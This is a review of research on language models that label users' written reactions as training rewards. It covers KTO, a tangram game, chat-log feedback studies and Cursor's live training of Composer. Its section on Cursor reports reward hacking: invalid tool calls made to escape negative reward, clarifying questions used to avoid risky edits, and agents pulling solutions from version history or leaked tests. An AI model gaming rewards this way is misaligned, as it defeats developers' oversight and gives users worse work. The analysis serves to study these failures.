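# Language models as labellers of feedback: how reliable are positive and negative labels as a training reward?

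## How a written reaction becomes a reward

People often respond in words to what a chatbot or other AI system produces. They thank it, correct it, repeat the request or give up. Such a *reaction* usually carries some information about whether the system did what the person wanted. Training a language model by reinforcement, however, requires a numerical reward, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages a given output. A language model can supply this number by reading the reaction and marking it positive or negative. The model that marks reactions is the *labeller* and the model being trained is the *learner*, though one model can be both. The main attraction of this method is its low cost, because developers don't need paid annotators or rating forms. They also get new data for as long as people use the system.

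### From output to update

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for OpenClaw, an AI agent that works on a person's own computer, and tested it on simulated users. In one test, a language model plays a student who wants homework solutions that do not look machine-written. The student gives the agent a school maths problem. The agent answers with bold text, numbered steps and the result in a box, and the student asks for a revision.

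The labeller now receives a prompt containing the agent's solution, the student's reply and the scoring rules. It must decide whether the output fulfilled the user's intent, using the reply as evidence. If the user says thanks or moves on, the score is 1. If the user asks for a correction, wants the task redone or restates the request, the score is −1. An ambiguous reply gets 0. A request for a change, which is easy to mistake for a neutral new instruction, always counts as negative feedback. The labeller reasons step by step and then writes its score. The system can also run the labeller several times and take the majority score. Under these rules, the student's request for a revision scores −1.

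The system stores that −1 with the solution as its reward. After every 16 such samples, it runs a training step that makes outputs marked 1 more likely and outputs marked −1 less likely. Outputs marked 0 have no effect. When Wang and colleagues trained on these labels alone, with the student as the only user, the agent took about 23 sessions on average to reach three in a row in which its opening reply suited the student. The student's first message never mentions the preference, so the agent could only have learned it from training.

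The −1 applies to the whole boxed solution, including arithmetic that may have been correct. It takes many samples for the formatting to emerge as what the rejected solutions have in common.

### What training does with the label

The simplest way to use the labels is *filtered fine-tuning*, in which developers discard all outputs except those marked positive and train the learner to imitate these by raising the probability it gives to each. They would discard the bold-and-boxed solution, but if the student then thanks the agent for a plain version, that version becomes a training example. A false positive (a positive label on failed work) does more harm than a false negative (a negative label on good work), because it gives the learner a failure to copy, while a false negative only removes one good example. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a small shopping agent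 largely this way every simulated night, giving lukewarm acceptance half the weight of praise.

*Policy gradient* methods can use the negative labels too. In the plainest version, each labelled output changes the learner's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log P(a | x; θ)

where x is the conversation so far, a is the output, P is the probability that the learner gives to that output, η is a small step size and R is the reward. The gradient term is the direction in which the output becomes more likely. With R = 1 the step is the one that fine-tuning on the output would take, and with R = −1 the learner takes the same step backwards.

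Training on a negative reward lowers an output's probability, P, and these updates need to be limited. The gradient of log P equals the gradient of P divided by P, so the updates can grow as the output becomes rarer, and log P has no lower bound. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) set the negative reward at only −0.1 and shrank each negative update further as the output lost probability. Wang and colleagues used clipping, so that once a probability has changed by a set amount, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

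Many current versions of these methods generate several outputs for the same request and reward each one relative to the group, so an average output has no effect on the model. Live reactions don't allow this comparison, because a person in an ordinary conversation reacts to only one output. Wang and colleagues therefore use the raw label instead. If the labeller marks nearly everything positive, training mostly reinforces what the model already does.

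Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for exactly this sort of data. Its best-known rival, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs two outputs for the same request and a verdict on which is better. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a mark of desirable or undesirable on each output. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO first measures how far the learner has moved on an output since training began:

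r = log [ P(a | x; θ) / P_ref(a | x) ]

Here P_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy of the model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is then

- for a positive label: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- for a negative label: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The reference point z₀ is the learner's average drift from the frozen copy, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λ are weights. If the learner makes a praised output more likely through a change that shifts its behaviour everywhere, z₀ rises along with r and the loss hardly falls. To lower it much, the learner has to learn what distinguishes the praised output.

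At β = 0.1, the S-curve is so flat at its ends that a positively labelled output with r − z₀ at −50 has less than 3% of the effect on the model's update that it would have at zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may protect the learner from labelling errors, since an output so far out of line with its label may well be mislabelled. They also acknowledge that KTO can ignore examples that are correctly labelled but hard to learn. With one positive for every ten negatives, the recommended weight on positives, λ_D, is 10 to 15 times the weight on negatives, λ_U, and any false positives get the same extra weight.

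KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, which shows that binary labels can be enough to train on. In the main experiments, those labels came from datasets of human preferences, with the preferred answer counted as desirable and the other as undesirable. The results don't show how well KTO works with labels that a language model has inferred from a person's reply.

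### Reading the person or judging the work

A language model can also score an output without seeing a reaction to it. A model used this way is called an *LLM judge*, and its errors have different causes from a labeller's. *OpenClaw-RL* contains prompts for both jobs. The judge prompt is for an agent that solves maths problems with software tools. The model sees the problem, the steps so far and the result of the latest step, and judges whether that step is helpful and correct. The homework prompt is for labelling, so the model decides how the student reacted to the answer.

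The homework labeller sees the solution as well as the reply, so its own assessment of the solution can influence the label. Kongsilp prevented this by showing the labeller the user's request, the kind of move the user made next and the user's words, but not what the agent did.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the best reason to keep the two separate. They took strong answers to hard questions, mostly in code and mathematics, planted an error in each, and had language models revise the answers with and without feedback in the style of a user. Feedback raised the share of errors repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for the stronger of two revising models, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the weaker one. They then asked an LLM judge to compare the revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had removed the error.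 For the stronger model, the judge chose the repaired answer 54.6% of the time; otherwise it called a tie or preferred the answer that was still wrong.

So feedback can point to faults that a capable judge overlooks. The experiment somewhat overstates how informative user feedback is, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback and spelled out the fix. Real users often know less about what went wrong.

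### Misreadings and misleading reactions

Failed work can get a positive label because the labeller misclassified the person's feedback, or because the person was wrong about the work. Kongsilp's experiments include a clear case of each.

In the simulated shop, a customer asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing. The customer replied that this was perfectly fine, thanked the agent for trying and said they would leave it for now. The labeller gave this reaction 100, its top score, with a confidence of 0.92. This is certainly a *misreading*, because the simulation had generated the reply as a polite way of giving up.

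The other case comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, so it cannot check whether a change was made. Customers thanked the agent for changes it had never properly made. The labeller read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. These were *misleading reactions*, in which the labeller reads the customer correctly but the customer is wrong about the work.

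A better labeller would have caught the error in the loafers case, but no labeller that works from reactions alone could have caught the errors in the bookings, because the customers did not have the information either. The two kinds of error can cancel out. If a customer gives thanks for a botched booking and the labeller mistakes the thanks for sarcasm, the negative label is correct for the booking even though it misrepresents the customer's reaction.

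### Measuring agreement

To test whether a labeller interprets people's reactions correctly, researchers compare its labels with the labels human readers give the same reactions. For example, human readers might label 20 of 100 reactions positive and 80 negative.

| | Labeller says positive | Labeller says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say positive | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Humans say negative | 10 | 70 | 80 |
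| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of the labeller's positives that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of actual positives that the labeller finds, 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that it marks positive, 10 of 80, or 12.5%. Its raw agreement with the correct labels is 85 of 100, or 85%.

That 85% sounds respectable until one considers a labeller that ignores the reactions and always says negative. It agrees with the humans 80% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

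κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. In the table, the labeller assigns positive in 25% of cases and the humans in 20%, so by chance they would both assign positive in 5% of cases (0.25 × 0.20) and both assign negative in 60% (0.75 × 0.80), for a total of 65%. Observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, which makes the labeller moderately useful. The labeller that always assigns negative is useless, although its observed agreement is only five points lower, at 80%. Its chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0.

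The labeller's precision depends on how common approval is. Kongsilp tuned the last version of the labeller to mark no more than about 3% of non-approving reactions as positive, and at that setting it kept 44% of the approving ones. If only 5 reactions in 100 are approving, as might happen with a weak agent, the labeller would correctly mark about 2.2 reactions as positive and wrongly mark about 2.9, so more than half of its positives would be wrong. Precision matters most for filtered fine-tuning, which trains only on the positives. Policy gradient methods also use the negatives. If the error rate is the same for both labels and below one half, the errors weaken the average reward in these methods but don't reverse it.

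Kappa also helps in deciding how far to trust a result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to check whether each revision had fixed its fault, and compared its verdicts with human annotation. Kappa was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24, not far above chance, on faults from real conversations. They report that the judge did even worse on the real conversations, choosing the repaired answer in 34% of cases for the stronger reviser. But with a kappa of 0.24, it is uncertain how many of those answers had been repaired, so the figures for planted errors are more trustworthy.

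What these measures mean depends on the reference the labels are compared with. Precision against human readings measures how well the labeller understands people. If the reference is the true outcome of the work, a label can also count as an error because the reaction was misleading, even if the labeller read it correctly. On τ²-bench, Kongsilp's labeller read the customers correctly, but its precision against outcomes was 20%.

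### Sentiment scores before prompted labellers

Researchers were turning comments into rewards before they could ask a language model to judge them. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired people in a game where one player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent comments after every round. The researchers collected 1,040 messages from 104 pairs and built artificial learners to take the human learner's place.

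The method split each comment into a sentiment score and a target. The score came from VADER, a sentiment tool made for social media, with its output scaled to range from −30 to 30. The target depended on the type of comment. Praise or criticism referred to the shapes the learner had just collected, advice about which corner to go to referred to the shapes there, and a remark about a colour or shape referred to that feature alone. For example, "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, and the whole score applied to yellow. The program then ran a regression to find the feature values that best explained the scores so far.

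With live human teachers, this literal version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds. A second version added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a comment with no detectable sentiment, such as "top left", as a recommendation, and it marked down features that the teacher had not mentioned. That version reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The improvement suggests that sentiment alone missed a good part of what the teachers meant.

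One comment from the game, "Top left would have been better", got a sentiment score of +17, even though it criticised what the learner had just done. Sumers and colleagues correctly credited the +17 to the top left corner. A system that ignored the comment's target and used the score alone as its reward would have encouraged the mistake.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, labelled 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, as good or bad using a crude property of the human's next message. Depending on the version, this was the message's length, its sentiment according to a classifier trained on tweets, or whether an emotion classifier detected joy in it. They left BlenderBot unchanged and trained another model to predict these labels from the conversation so far. They then had BlenderBot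 draft 20 candidate replies at a time and sent the one with the highest predicted probability of being labelled good.

Crowdworkers preferred the replies chosen for joy to the ordinary ones, with wins exceeding losses by 9.5 percentage points. Choosing for joy also halved the share of controversial replies, from 17% to 8.5%, and cut the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 6%. Choosing replies likely to draw an answer of at least 20 words did about as well with crowdworkers, with a margin of 12 points, but raised the share of unfriendly replies to 12.5%. Because a word count worked about as well as an emotion classifier, the crowdworkers' preference is weak evidence that the classifier detected what users thought of the reply.

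Pang and colleagues call their signals coarse proxies. Their classifiers struggled with very short messages, so a bot's reply counted as good only if the human turn that followed was positive or joyful and at least five words long. A user who wrote "Perfect, thanks" therefore marked the reply as bad. The emotion classifier also didn't identify what the emotion was about. Someone who answers a kind and sensible reply by saying more about a bereavement will sound sad, so the rule counts that reply as bad too.

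## The view that language models read feedback well enough to train on

BlenderBot's labels counted "Perfect, thanks" against the chatbot, though a person would understand it as approval without seeing the rest of the conversation. The first argument for using language models as labellers is that people express approval and frustration in much the same way whatever the task, so a model that reads ordinary language well should recognise both.

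### Why reading feedback should be easier than doing the task

Chen and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. They hold that feedback in conversation takes up only a small part of language. It can be direct, such as "great!" or "not again", or indirect, as when a person rephrases a request or moves on to the next one. A human helper can tell from such cues how things are going, even with little understanding of the task. Chen and colleagues expected a language model to do the same, including on tasks it fails.

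Much of the method's appeal depends on reading feedback being easier than doing the task, because a weak model could then label the reactions to its own work and improve from them. If a labeller had to be good at the task itself, developers would need a model better than the learner before they could train the learner.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) adds that a label tied to a person's words leaves less room for the model's own biases than an LLM judge's verdict does. LLM judges, for example, tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Anyone who doubts a label can also look up the words it came from.

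Ratings are scarce, which makes written reactions more attractive. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences from people's behaviour as they read, reports that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied.

Chen and colleagues have some direct evidence that reactions are easy to read. They asked three people to annotate the same conversations from a picture game, described below. The annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the player was satisfied, but only 65% of the time on what the model should have done. Part of that gap arises because the game allows far more moves than the satisfaction question has answers. They agreed 85% of the time on the simpler question of whether the model had moved correctly, so reading the reaction was still easier than judging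 the move.

### A picture game with real players

Chen and colleagues tested the argument on a game that their model played badly. A human speaker and a model see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. Three to five are targets, and only the speaker knows which. The speaker describes the targets, and the model selects or deselects figures in response. They win if the model has selected all the targets and nothing else within ten turns each. The descriptions are often ambiguous because one person may see a bat where another sees a lowercase w.

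In one game, the speaker asked for a letter S and rejected the model's first two choices. The speaker replied "correct" to the third and asked for a rabbit facing right. The model then selected a bird, and the speaker said that it was a bird. Each reply indicates whether the previous choice was right, and a labeller can tell this without knowing what a tangram rabbit looks like.

The player was IDEFICS2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that handles text and images. With prompting alone it did no better than chance, so Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 90 successful turns from games between humans. The labeller was IDEFICS2-8B without this fine-tuning. Its input included the text of the conversation but not the figures, so it could not have judged the moves independently. The input also left out whether the game ended in a win.

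A positive label became a reward of 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. Chen and colleagues compared six versions of the system, each pairing one of three training methods (filtered fine-tuning, policy gradient and KTO) with one of two kinds of labeller. One kind had to choose between positive and negative, and the other could also answer neutral. In each round, every version played about 330 games with crowdworkers, then trained on all its games so far. The experiment took 7,230 games over four weeks and cost $11,180, though a company with a product already in use would not have to pay people to play.

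All six versions started from the same model, which won 31.4% of its games. Their success rates after each of the first three rounds of training were as follows.

| Training method | Labels available | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | Positive, negative | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Positive, neutral, negative | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
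| Policy gradient | Positive, negative | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| Policy gradient | Positive, neutral, negative | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| KTO | Positive, negative | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% |
| KTO | Positive, neutral, negative | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% |

Chen and colleagues continued the leading version for three more rounds. It stalled at about 77% for two rounds, then reached 81.9%. By then it needed 6.7 turns per game on average, down from 8.9, and it responded to a single instruction exactly as a human annotator would 52% of the time, up from 31%. Pairs of humans won all 50 of their games and averaged 4.6 turns.

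Almost none of the improvement came from the players learning how to talk to the model. Their instructions did become shorter in the early rounds, as usually happens when people get used to a partner. To measure the effect of this practice, Chen and colleagues brought back the untrained first model during the final round, and it won 33.0% of its games.

The labels, however, must explain most of the improvement. Apart from the 90 human turns, the training data consisted of the model's own moves, and a model that copies all its moves learns to play the way it already plays. The model could improve this much only because the labels separated the moves worth copying from the rest.

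### Why the positive labels did most of the work

Both versions trained only on positives finished the third round ahead of the four that also used negatives. Each figure is based on about 330 games, so the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. Some of the smaller gaps could therefore be chance, but the extra information from negatives did not improve the results.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to how little the model can learn from a negative label in such a game. Each turn, the model can change the status of any combination of the ten figures, so it has about a thousand possible moves. A positive label identifies a move that worked, whereas a negative label discourages one that failed and shifts probability to the others, most of which are also wrong.

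Labelling errors probably contributed too. The labeller rarely labelled a rejection as positive, but about 15% of its labels were negative even though the move had satisfied the speaker, for instance when the speaker had gone straight on to the next target. Filtered fine-tuning discards these good moves, while policy gradient and KTO train the model to avoid them.

The neutral option did not help filtered fine-tuning either. A labeller with this option labelled more of the good moves neutral, and training then ignored them. Chen and colleagues concluded that slightly noisier data was worth having if there was more of it. That conclusion suits a setting with few false positives, where the extra data is mostly good moves.

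Only KTO with two labels got worse. In the second round it began to produce nonsensical commands, such as "Deselect select select". For the third round, Chen and colleagues changed its weights and blocked illegal commands, which removed the nonsense but did not restore the quality of its play. They suspect that KTO works poorly with repeated fine-tuning. The other two methods started from the base model each round, while KTO continued from its previous state, so any damage could build up. Policy gradient also trained on negative labels from the same kind of labeller and reached 70.7%, so poor labels alone can't explain the collapse.

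### What the game leaves out

In the tangram game, people nearly always know whether the model has succeeded, because the speaker's screen marks the targets and shows a wrong selection in red. The experiment therefore contains almost no misleading reactions. Its results support the claim that a modest model can read people well enough to learn from them, but they provide almost no evidence about cases where people misjudge the work, as the τ²-bench customers did when they thanked the agent for bookings it had got wrong.

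The reactions were also unusually easy to connect to their causes, because each one followed within seconds and concerned a single move. Chen and colleagues note that in summarisation or question answering, the signals may be more complex and further apart. They think that even in the game the model learned less about later turns, where success depends on a longer stretch of conversation.

The choice of players also favoured learning. The main study used 33 experienced crowdworkers who had passed a quiz. They earned a bonus for winning, which gave them a reason to keep correcting the model. A dissatisfied ordinary user can close the window without reacting. Chen and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could teach a deployed system harmful behaviour by praising it.

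Training specialised the model in tangrams, and Chen and colleagues expect that it lost some of its other abilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such training can improve a general assistant.

### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked for the same kind of signal in a far less controlled setting. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 language models, in which nobody had set the users a task or paid them to take part. One of the researchers went through the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange. Removing those that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

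| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you" | 9 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues count the first four categories as negative, although a request for clarification can mean that the answer was on the right track. They found little approval partly because they looked only for explicit cues. They did not count a satisfied user moving on to the next question as feedback, though this was a common form of approval in the tangram game. People also have more reason to complain than to give thanks, because a correction may get them a better answer.

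Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, collected feedback on a larger scale by finding and classifying it in the 334,319 conversations that were long enough. It produced 173,859 samples from 115,312 conversations, about one in nine of the original million. These totals are rough, because fewer than half of the passages the model extracted in a test matched the hand annotation. Negative samples outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1.

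Don-Yehiya and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 8,448 of the positive samples. A human evaluator compared 100 answers from each trained model with answers from the same model before this training, and preferred the trained model's answer in 69% to 81.5% of cases. The figure was 77% for Mistral-7B, the largest of the three.

A second comparison makes that result much weaker support for the labels than it seems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on the same number of conversations chosen at random, regardless of feedback. They then had three automatic judges compare each trained version with the original model.

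| Training data for Mistral-7B | Judge 1 (Eurus) | Judge 2 (FsfairX) | Judge 3 (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Conversations with positive feedback | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| The same, then KTO with negative feedback added | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Training on a random sample of the collection, without any labels, produced most of the gain, because the original Mistral-7B had not been trained as a chat assistant and many of the answers came from stronger models that had. Choosing answers that users had approved of added three to six points, and the negative samples added another one to four.

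If random conversations are nearly as useful for training as approved ones, a wrongly labelled conversation does the model very little harm. This would weaken the argument by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that good results from training on imprecise data show how much potential the feedback has. The same error rate could do much more harm when a model learns from its own output, because a false positive may then be a plain failure instead of a decent answer from a stronger model.

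Neither experiment repeatedly trained a model on ordinary users' reactions to its own work. Chen and colleagues showed that a model can improve a great deal by labelling reactions to its own work, but only in a game. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found usable feedback in everyday conversations, but they trained on those conversations only once, and most of the answers came from other models.

### Live training at Cursor

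Cursor, a company that makes a widely used AI coding tool, has done something close to this. (Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the tool became Grok Build at the end of November 2026.) The company's first attempt at live training relied on whether users accepted or ignored suggestions from Tab, its code-completion feature, rather than on anything they wrote. In September 2025, Cursor announced that a version of Tab trained online made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

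*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor extended the idea to Composer, the model that writes and edits code as an agent. Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version into rewards. It then updates the model, runs tests to catch anything that has got worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions to make progress.

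Their main reason for training on real users is that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but find it hard to simulate the programmer. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor adds that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and will then try tricks it would not use in production.

Jackson and colleagues give three results from a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5:

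- the agent's edits stayed in the user's code more often (+2.28%)
- users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups (−3.13%)
- responses arrived faster (−10.3% in waiting time).

These are the only figures from a commercial product in this part of the debate, and they change in the direction supporters of the method would expect. But the changes are small and hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues do not state whether they are relative or in percentage points, how many people took part, or how large the margins of error are. Faster responses might account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction. And if the reward includes the first two measures, their improvement shows that training raised what it was designed to raise, but not that the code was better.

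### What Cursor has not disclosed

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor decides that a follow-up is dissatisfied, but a later post by Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*, partly does. They write that Cursor uses a language model to read users' replies and judge whether they were satisfied. In their account, a user moving on to the next feature is strong evidence that the agent did its job, while a user pasting in a stack trace (the error report a program prints when it crashes) shows that it did not.

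Heule and Katz were writing about tests of the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and context. Cursor gives different versions of the harness to different users and compares the results. The labels help staff choose between versions, and neither post establishes that Cursor also uses them as rewards for Composer. Cursor might train on them, on some other measure of dissatisfaction, or mainly on whether users keep the edits. It has not published the labeller's accuracy or how much weight it gives a written reaction.

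A labeller that makes random errors can still rank two versions of a product correctly, given enough users, because the errors affect both versions equally. But when the labels are used as a reward, the model being trained can learn any behaviour that produces positive labels, including behaviour that the labeller wrongly marks as positive.

Cursor also uses feedback less directly. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Robinson (2026) says that users' comments and ratings help the company find a model's weaknesses, which it classifies and uses to build harder tests and training tasks. A mislabelled comment then does limited damage, since the reward comes from something else, such as whether the code passes its tests. Robinson also mentions small reward and judge models derived from Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, but doesn't specify whether any of them reads users'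 replies.

It is unclear how much Cursor still relies on live training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the larger model it released with SpaceXAI in July 2026 learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Cursor's account of the model's reinforcement learning describes specially constructed problems with verifiable solutions and does not mention live rewards from users.

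The other systems discussed so far are even less informative about commercial practice, because BlenderBot's labels came from cruder signals and OpenClaw-RL's published tests used simulated users. Cursor is therefore the closest to a large-scale trial of the method, but its public accounts don't describe the step needed to count it as one.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor has been more open about what went wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers want.

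The first involved tool calls, which Composer writes in a set format to read files and run commands. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because the example would then be thrown out instead of earning a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as negatives.

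The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could not lose reward for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made another question a worse choice than a risky edit. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

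Even a perfect labeller would not have prevented either trick. When the model made broken tool calls, Cursor's own filter discarded the evidence, and when it asked questions, the reward did not penalise it for leaving work undone. The argument that language models can read feedback well enough concerns only one step in the process, and a model under training can exploit the others.

### Whether real users expose the gaming

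Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Each attempt to game the reward also serves as a bug report that helps Cursor improve the system.

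The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want. A model can game the reward only where that assumption is false, so the argument does not apply to the cases it is meant to cover.

Cursor's own examples also fit the argument poorly. Jackson and colleagues write that they caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, and their evidence is a fall in the share of responses with edits. Users may well have found the questions tiresome, but their reactions did not correct the model. Both satisfaction measures that Cursor reports could even have improved, because more of a model's edits survive when it avoids risky ones, and a user who answers a question has not sent a complaint. Users' reactions also could not have corrected the model's broken tool calls while Cursor was discarding those examples, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

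Simulations also reveal more than the argument implies. Robinson reports that during Cursor's training on constructed tasks, people again found cheating by looking at what the agents did. The agents searched a project's version history for the finished solution and looked online for copies of public tests that gave away the answers. Cursor then removed the history and restricted access to the web.

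The reply still has some merit. Developers can monitor much more in a live product, and a trick that makes the product noticeably worse should eventually show up in complaints, abandoned sessions or deleted code. Cursor can compare two versions on real work before it commits to one. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become more informative as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

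All of this works only for faults that users notice and react to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that when feedback comes from signals such as clicks, copies and skips, a missing reaction is not a definite negative, and some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction. Written replies have similar problems. A drop in dissatisfied follow-ups may mean that Composer's code improved, or that its faults took longer to surface. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears the following week comes too late to count as a reaction to that edit.

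## The view that positive and negative labels mislead training

A user's reaction may be a poor guide to the quality of an answer even when it arrives in time and the labeller reads it correctly. Some users praise answers that no developer would want repeated, and others complain about answers that were right. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, make the fullest case that this matters for training. They built on a 2024 experiment in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on praised answers, and found that promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse.

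### Two collections of conversations

Liu and colleagues used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection from the 2024 experiment. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question anonymous models and rank the answers, so many of the requests are short, odd or ill-defined tests. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They more often had a real task, and they wrote longer and more complex requests.

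GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the messages, but its labels matched the researchers' own (positive, negative or no feedback) for only 55% of messages in complete conversations. Labelling errors may therefore explain some of the problems that Liu and colleagues found, although random errors would make praised and criticised answers look more alike instead of creating differences between them.

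### What people praise

Liu and colleagues took three samples of 1,000 requests from each collection: requests whose answers had drawn praise, requests whose answers had drawn criticism, and requests chosen at random. They rated the toxicity of each request with a tool called Perspective API. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In one conversation they reproduce, the user praises the model for *jailbreaking*, or producing something its safety training should have prevented.

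They also rated the requests on seven qualities, including how specific they were and how much problem-solving they called for. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise had the lowest average score, 0.181, compared with 0.231 for those that led to criticism and 0.311 for random ones. Many of the praised exchanges were again jailbreak attempts, in which the user encouraged the model to continue with a harmful task. These users praise the model to steer the conversation, so a labeller that records their praise as satisfaction rewards the model for going along with them.

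WildChat showed the opposite pattern. Requests that led to praise scored 0.331, above both other groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that users were praising good answers to concrete and challenging requests, but their detailed scores suggest that much of the praise probably came from people who wanted a story or other creative writing. The praised requests scored far higher than random ones on creativity (0.546 against 0.236), but lower on specificity, domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Without the creativity score, the praised requests would average about 0.30 and the random ones about 0.33.

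This evidence is indirect, because a model can answer a vague or silly request well, and Liu and colleagues did not rate the praised answers. They did show that positive labels come from an unusual selection of requests.

The selection matters more because praise is rare. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found praise in 1.25% of all user messages in WildChat, so a fairly small group of users with unusual aims can supply a large share of the positive labels.

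### Complaints about answers that were right

Negative labels have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues checked whether users were complaining about refusals instead of bad answers. The results seemed reassuring, because refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before criticism.

Even a few such complaints can do a lot of damage, however. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort WildChat users' reactions into five grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral grade and used the remaining 186,000 examples to train a reward model, which learns to score answers. They checked a sample by hand and found that the labeller usually recognised praise and criticism correctly, but some of the criticism came from users whose requests the chatbot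 had been right to refuse. They had the labeller look for these cases, and it corrected about 572 of them.

Peng and colleagues then trained a second reward model without the corrections. On test questions where the right choice was to refuse, its accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 90.4% for the corrected model. On harmless requests, where the right choice was to help, its accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 72.0%. The uncorrected model had learned to favour compliance almost regardless of the request, and the mistaken labels behind this made up only about 0.3% of the data. The users really were dissatisfied, so the reactions themselves were misleading. However, refusal accuracy was fragile in general, and it also fell to 68.3% when they left out a batch of examples with implied praise.

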